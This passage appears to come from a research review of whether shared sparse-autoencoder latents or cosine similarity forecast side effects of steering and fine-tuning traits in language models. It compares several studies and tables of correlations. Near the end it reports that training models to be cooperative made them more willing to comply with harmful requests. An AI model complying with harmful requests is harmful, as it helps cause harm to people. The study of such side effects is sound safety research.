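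This doesn't quite refute the use of overlap, because two vectors at right angles can each overlap with a third. For instance, (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine of zero with each other, but each has a cosine of 0.71 with (1, 1). If the autonomy vector were like the third vector, overlap would have predicted both effects. Its latent overlap with the other two can't be computed, because it comes from layer 22 and a different SAE. In the residual stream, its cosines with the tool-use and risk vectors are only 0.074 and 0.086. Comparing vectors across layers is rough, but these layers are adjacent, and cosines this small give no reason to expect effects of this size. For a forecast based on vectors, these two cosines are a bigger problem than the −0.017.

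A count of shared latents might have predicted the side effects better than the signed overlap did. Of the 16,384 latents, 113 account for half the squared length of the tool-use vector, and 83 account for half that of the risk vector. These two groups could share many latents whose contributions cancel in the cosine, as in the example of humour and disdain, or they could share none. The study doesn't report how many they share, so its result is evidence against the signed overlap as a predictor but doesn't test the plain count.

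The autonomy measure is another reason for caution. An agent scores 1 in a scenario if it never asks the user anything, so an agent that makes no tool calls counts as fully autonomous. At the strength used in the table, the agent made no tool calls in 58% of scenarios with the tool-use vector, compared with 38% without steering. The risk vector mostly suppressed tool calls. It had the same effect on autonomy as the persistence vector, 1.29, as might be expected if both stopped nearly all the questions.

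The table omits the deference measure because it is the exact reverse of the autonomy measure. Steering toward deference made the agent less deferential (d = −0.52), and steering toward persistence made it less persistent. Perhaps strong steering in any direction stops this agent from asking questions. A comparison with random directions would test this, but all 35 steered conditions used trait vectors.

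Edits that fail to change their own trait are also a poor test of forecasts about other traits. Hunter and colleagues excluded 24 of their 240 edits for this reason. The persistence vector would be excluded under such a rule, and the study classes the risk vector as a failure. The risk probe recognised its trait about as well as the tool-use probe did, explaining 79.5% of the variance against 79.2%. But in one of the study's tables, the risk vector had at best no effect on the number of active tool calls, though the cross-trait results put that effect at 0.26.

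Fifty scenarios are enough to detect large effects but leave their sizes uncertain. For example, the 95% confidence interval for the autonomy vector's effect on tool use runs from about 0.6 to 1.4. All the measures come from the same record of tool calls, so they are likely to be correlated. Only tool use and risk share a layer and an SAE, so latents can be compared for just one pair of traits, which is too few to test whether pairs with more overlap have more spillover.

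Side effects also changed with steering strength and timing, even though the vector, and therefore its list of latents, stayed the same. At one and a half times the strength used in the table, the tool-use vector made the agent search the web compulsively, and only 26% of scenarios had no tool call. The autonomy vector had no detectable effect when added only while the agent was writing, but it had a large effect when also added while the agent read the prompt.

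The vectors did differ in the kind of action they increased. The autonomy vector raised code execution from 0% to 48% of the agent's tool calls, whereas the tool-use vector, at higher strength, produced web searches 88% of the time. As with misalignment, latents might be more useful for forecasting such differences, but the study doesn't label the latents in its vectors.

Low cosines aren't always misleading, either. Feng and colleagues found that compassion and extraversion were nearly independent at every layer they tried, from 18 to 22.

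### Predicting which values will change

In *Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to use a graph to forecast spillover between values. They asked Gemma-2B-IT and Llama3-8B-IT yes-or-no questions about 17 values, such as achievement, empathy and avoiding uncertainty. A model's score for a value is the average of its answers, counting +1 for in favour, −1 for against and 0 for unsure.

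To see how the values move together, they gave each model 100 roles, each with a name, job and personality type, plus an empty role. They also picked the 25 latents most active on the words "your values" in the prompt and multiplied each latent's activation there by 100. Each combination of a role and a latent gave one set of 17 scores, for a total of 2,525 sets per model.

They then applied the Peter–Clark algorithm, a standard method for inferring causes from correlations. It starts with a link between every pair of values and removes a link if the two values are statistically independent when certain others are held constant. It then gives the remaining links a direction where their pattern allows. The forecast is that changing one value will also change those downstream of it in the graph and leave the rest unchanged.

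Kang and colleagues tested this with 25 new roles and new questions. For comparison, they asked GPT-4o to draw a graph from Schwartz's theory of human values, a standard account in psychology of which values support or oppose each other. The table shows how often values changed when each graph predicted that they would, and when it predicted that they wouldn't:

| Model and method | Learned graph: expected | Learned graph: unexpected | GPT-4o's graph: expected | GPT-4o's graph: unexpected |
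|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, latents | 57% | 51% | 43% | 53% |
| Llama, latents | 74% | 46% | 49% | 55% |
| Gemma, roles | 69% | 56% | 51% | 60% |
| Llama, roles | 57% | 47% | 45% | 50% |

In Llama, the learned graph does fairly well at separating the values that latents move from those they don't, with a gap of 28 points. In Gemma the gap is only 6 points, so the forecast is little better than chance. GPT-4o's graph does worse than chance under latent steering, because the values it predicted would change were more stable than the others.

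Several features of the test make it easier than forecasting a new trait edit. The roles and questions were new, but the 25 latents had already been used to build the graph. Any difference in a value's score counts as a change, so one altered answer is enough, and the forecast doesn't include whether the value will rise or fall. Kang and colleagues use the latents only to disturb the model and do not compute which latents two values share. Their graph is learned from measured changes, so it is closer to a summary of a cross-effect matrix than to a forecast made without one.

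Another of their results bears more directly on effect-weighted overlap, which assumes that an experimenter can measure a latent's effect once and reuse it. Kang and colleagues calculated the shares of roles in which each value rose, fell or stayed the same for each latent, then compared these shares between the training and test roles. For the 20 latents in their main table, the average similarity ranged from 0.66 to 0.99, and only two were below 0.8. This is encouraging, although a latent that left most roles unchanged both times would also score high. Individual questions were less consistent, with about one change in the opposite direction for every five.

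### Forecasting the effects of fine-tuning

Forecasting the effects of fine-tuning requires guessing which latents the training will change. In *SAE as a Crystal Ball*, Zhang and colleagues pick 100 latents using worked examples in the prompt. They checked this list by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 817 mathematics problems, and 57 of the 100 latents that changed most were on it. Two random lists of 100 latents from the same dictionary would share fewer than one on average. The overlap was 62 for training on code and 57 for training on conversations about men's mental health.

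Besides the simpler score described earlier, which adds up the latents' activations on another subject's questions, they tried one that measures how much the latents respond to worked examples from that subject:

score = (1/N) Σ_q Σ_{i∈D} (h_i(q with examples) − h_i(q))²

D is the set of 100 latents, h_i is the activation of latent i, and the outer sum runs over N questions q. The score for engineering is high if mathematics training changes the same latents that engineering examples activate.

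Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned three models on the mathematics problems and compared the scores with changes in accuracy on subjects from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam. The correlation was above 0.6 for the simpler score and above 0.75 for the one with examples. For Qwen, the score with examples had a correlation of 0.77 after training on code and 0.71 after training on the health conversations. These are the best results for any forecast based on latents, and the forecasts were made before the edit. When Zhang and colleagues added engineering and law questions to the training data in proportion to the two scores, the fine-tuned model performed evenly on both subjects.

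The test was favourable to the score, though. It included only the subjects with the largest and smallest changes, and leaving out the middle tends to raise a correlation. The score also has no sign, so it can't distinguish gains from losses. That didn't matter here because nearly all the changes were losses, but it would matter for traits, which can rise or fall.

As baselines, Zhang and colleagues tried predicting the changes with a probe on the model's raw activations and with another on all the SAE's latents, but neither gave a meaningful correlation. The choice of latents therefore seems to matter. Lower-ranked latents gave worse forecasts, and so did a smaller dictionary (16,000 latents instead of 131,000). The baselines don't include the cosine similarity between the shift caused by mathematics examples and the shift caused by engineering examples, which would have been the natural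 comparison and would have needed no SAE.

Using another model's results as the forecast is a stronger baseline than either probe. Accuracy fell the most on engineering in all three models, by 9 to 12%. Across 13 subjects in the published results, the sizes of the changes in Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct correlate at about 0.77. Someone with the results from one of these fine-tuned models could therefore have forecast the changes in the other about as well as the latents did, at least for this training set.

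The method did poorly for reinforcement learning, where the latents that moved in the prompt overlapped less with those that moved in training, and the correlation with accuracy was low. The correlation became strong when Zhang and colleagues replaced the forecast list with the latents that had actually changed. The scoring step therefore works in this case, and the difficulty is knowing the list beforehand.

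Measurements by Hunter and colleagues suggest that the same difficulty could arise with traits. They compared the spillover from eight worked examples in the prompt with that from fine-tuning on 50 examples. The rank correlation was 0.67 in the base model, Qwen3.5-9B-Base, but only 0.16 in the chat-trained version. If worked examples move different traits from those that training moves, the latents they pick out could easily be the wrong ones. Spillover from an instruction to show the trait matched fine-tuning better, with a correlation of 0.58. This gives some support to lists of latents derived from contrasting instructions, the source of most trait vectors.

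### No direct comparison yet

No published study appears to have tested both shared latents and cosine similarity against measured spillover on the same pairs of traits. The evidence that shared latents predict spillover is therefore all indirect.

The parts needed to compare shared latents with measured side effects exist in separate studies. Ong and colleagues report cosines and a matrix of measured side effects for 67 behaviours. Der and colleagues list latents for eight traits from one SAE but don't measure side effects. Courtis and Hu rank latents for the Big Five with a single SAE at layer 19 of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, so their lists could be compared directly. But five traits make only ten pairs, so a correlation would have to exceed about 0.63 to reach the usual standard of significance, even if the pairs were independent. The pairs aren't independent, because each trait appears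 in four of them.

Hunter and colleagues have the largest set of measurements for fine-tuning. They tried many forecasts, none of which uses SAE latents. These are the rank correlations with the measured spillover:

| Forecast of spillover from fine-tuning | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Same fine-tuning on the other models | 0.71 |
| An instruction to show the trait, same model | 0.58 |
| Drift (average effect of the other edits) | 0.58 |
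| Reinforcement learning for the trait, same model | 0.42 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, best conditions | 0.35 |
| Fine-tuning on data with no particular trait | 0.34 |
| Correlations between traits in people | 0.32 |
| The model's own prediction | 0.24 |
| Spillover in the reverse direction | 0.18 |

Claude saw the test questions and scoring instructions but no results. In one condition, Hunter and colleagues told it to assume that spillover follows the alignment between trait directions. Claude had no access to activations and could only guess at the alignment, so this condition doesn't test cosine similarity. They came closer to such a test in an early version of the experiment, where they looked for groups of traits that move together. Of the six groups they found in the models' behaviour, only empathy also appeared in the activation shifts more clearly than chance would explain.

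Forecasting with an instruction in the prompt scores 0.58 in the table, takes almost no effort to try, and needs no access to activations. An overlap score requires an SAE and hundreds of encoded texts, so it ought to beat 0.58 or add something when combined with the prompt-based forecast. Improvement would be most useful on trait pairs that other forecasts get wrong. For example, training a model to be cooperative made all three models more punitive and more willing to comply with harmful requests, the latter by 0.84 standard deviations on average. Correlations between human traits predict the opposite. If compliance had been on a cooperative model's list of latents, someone could have predicted the increase in compliance before training.
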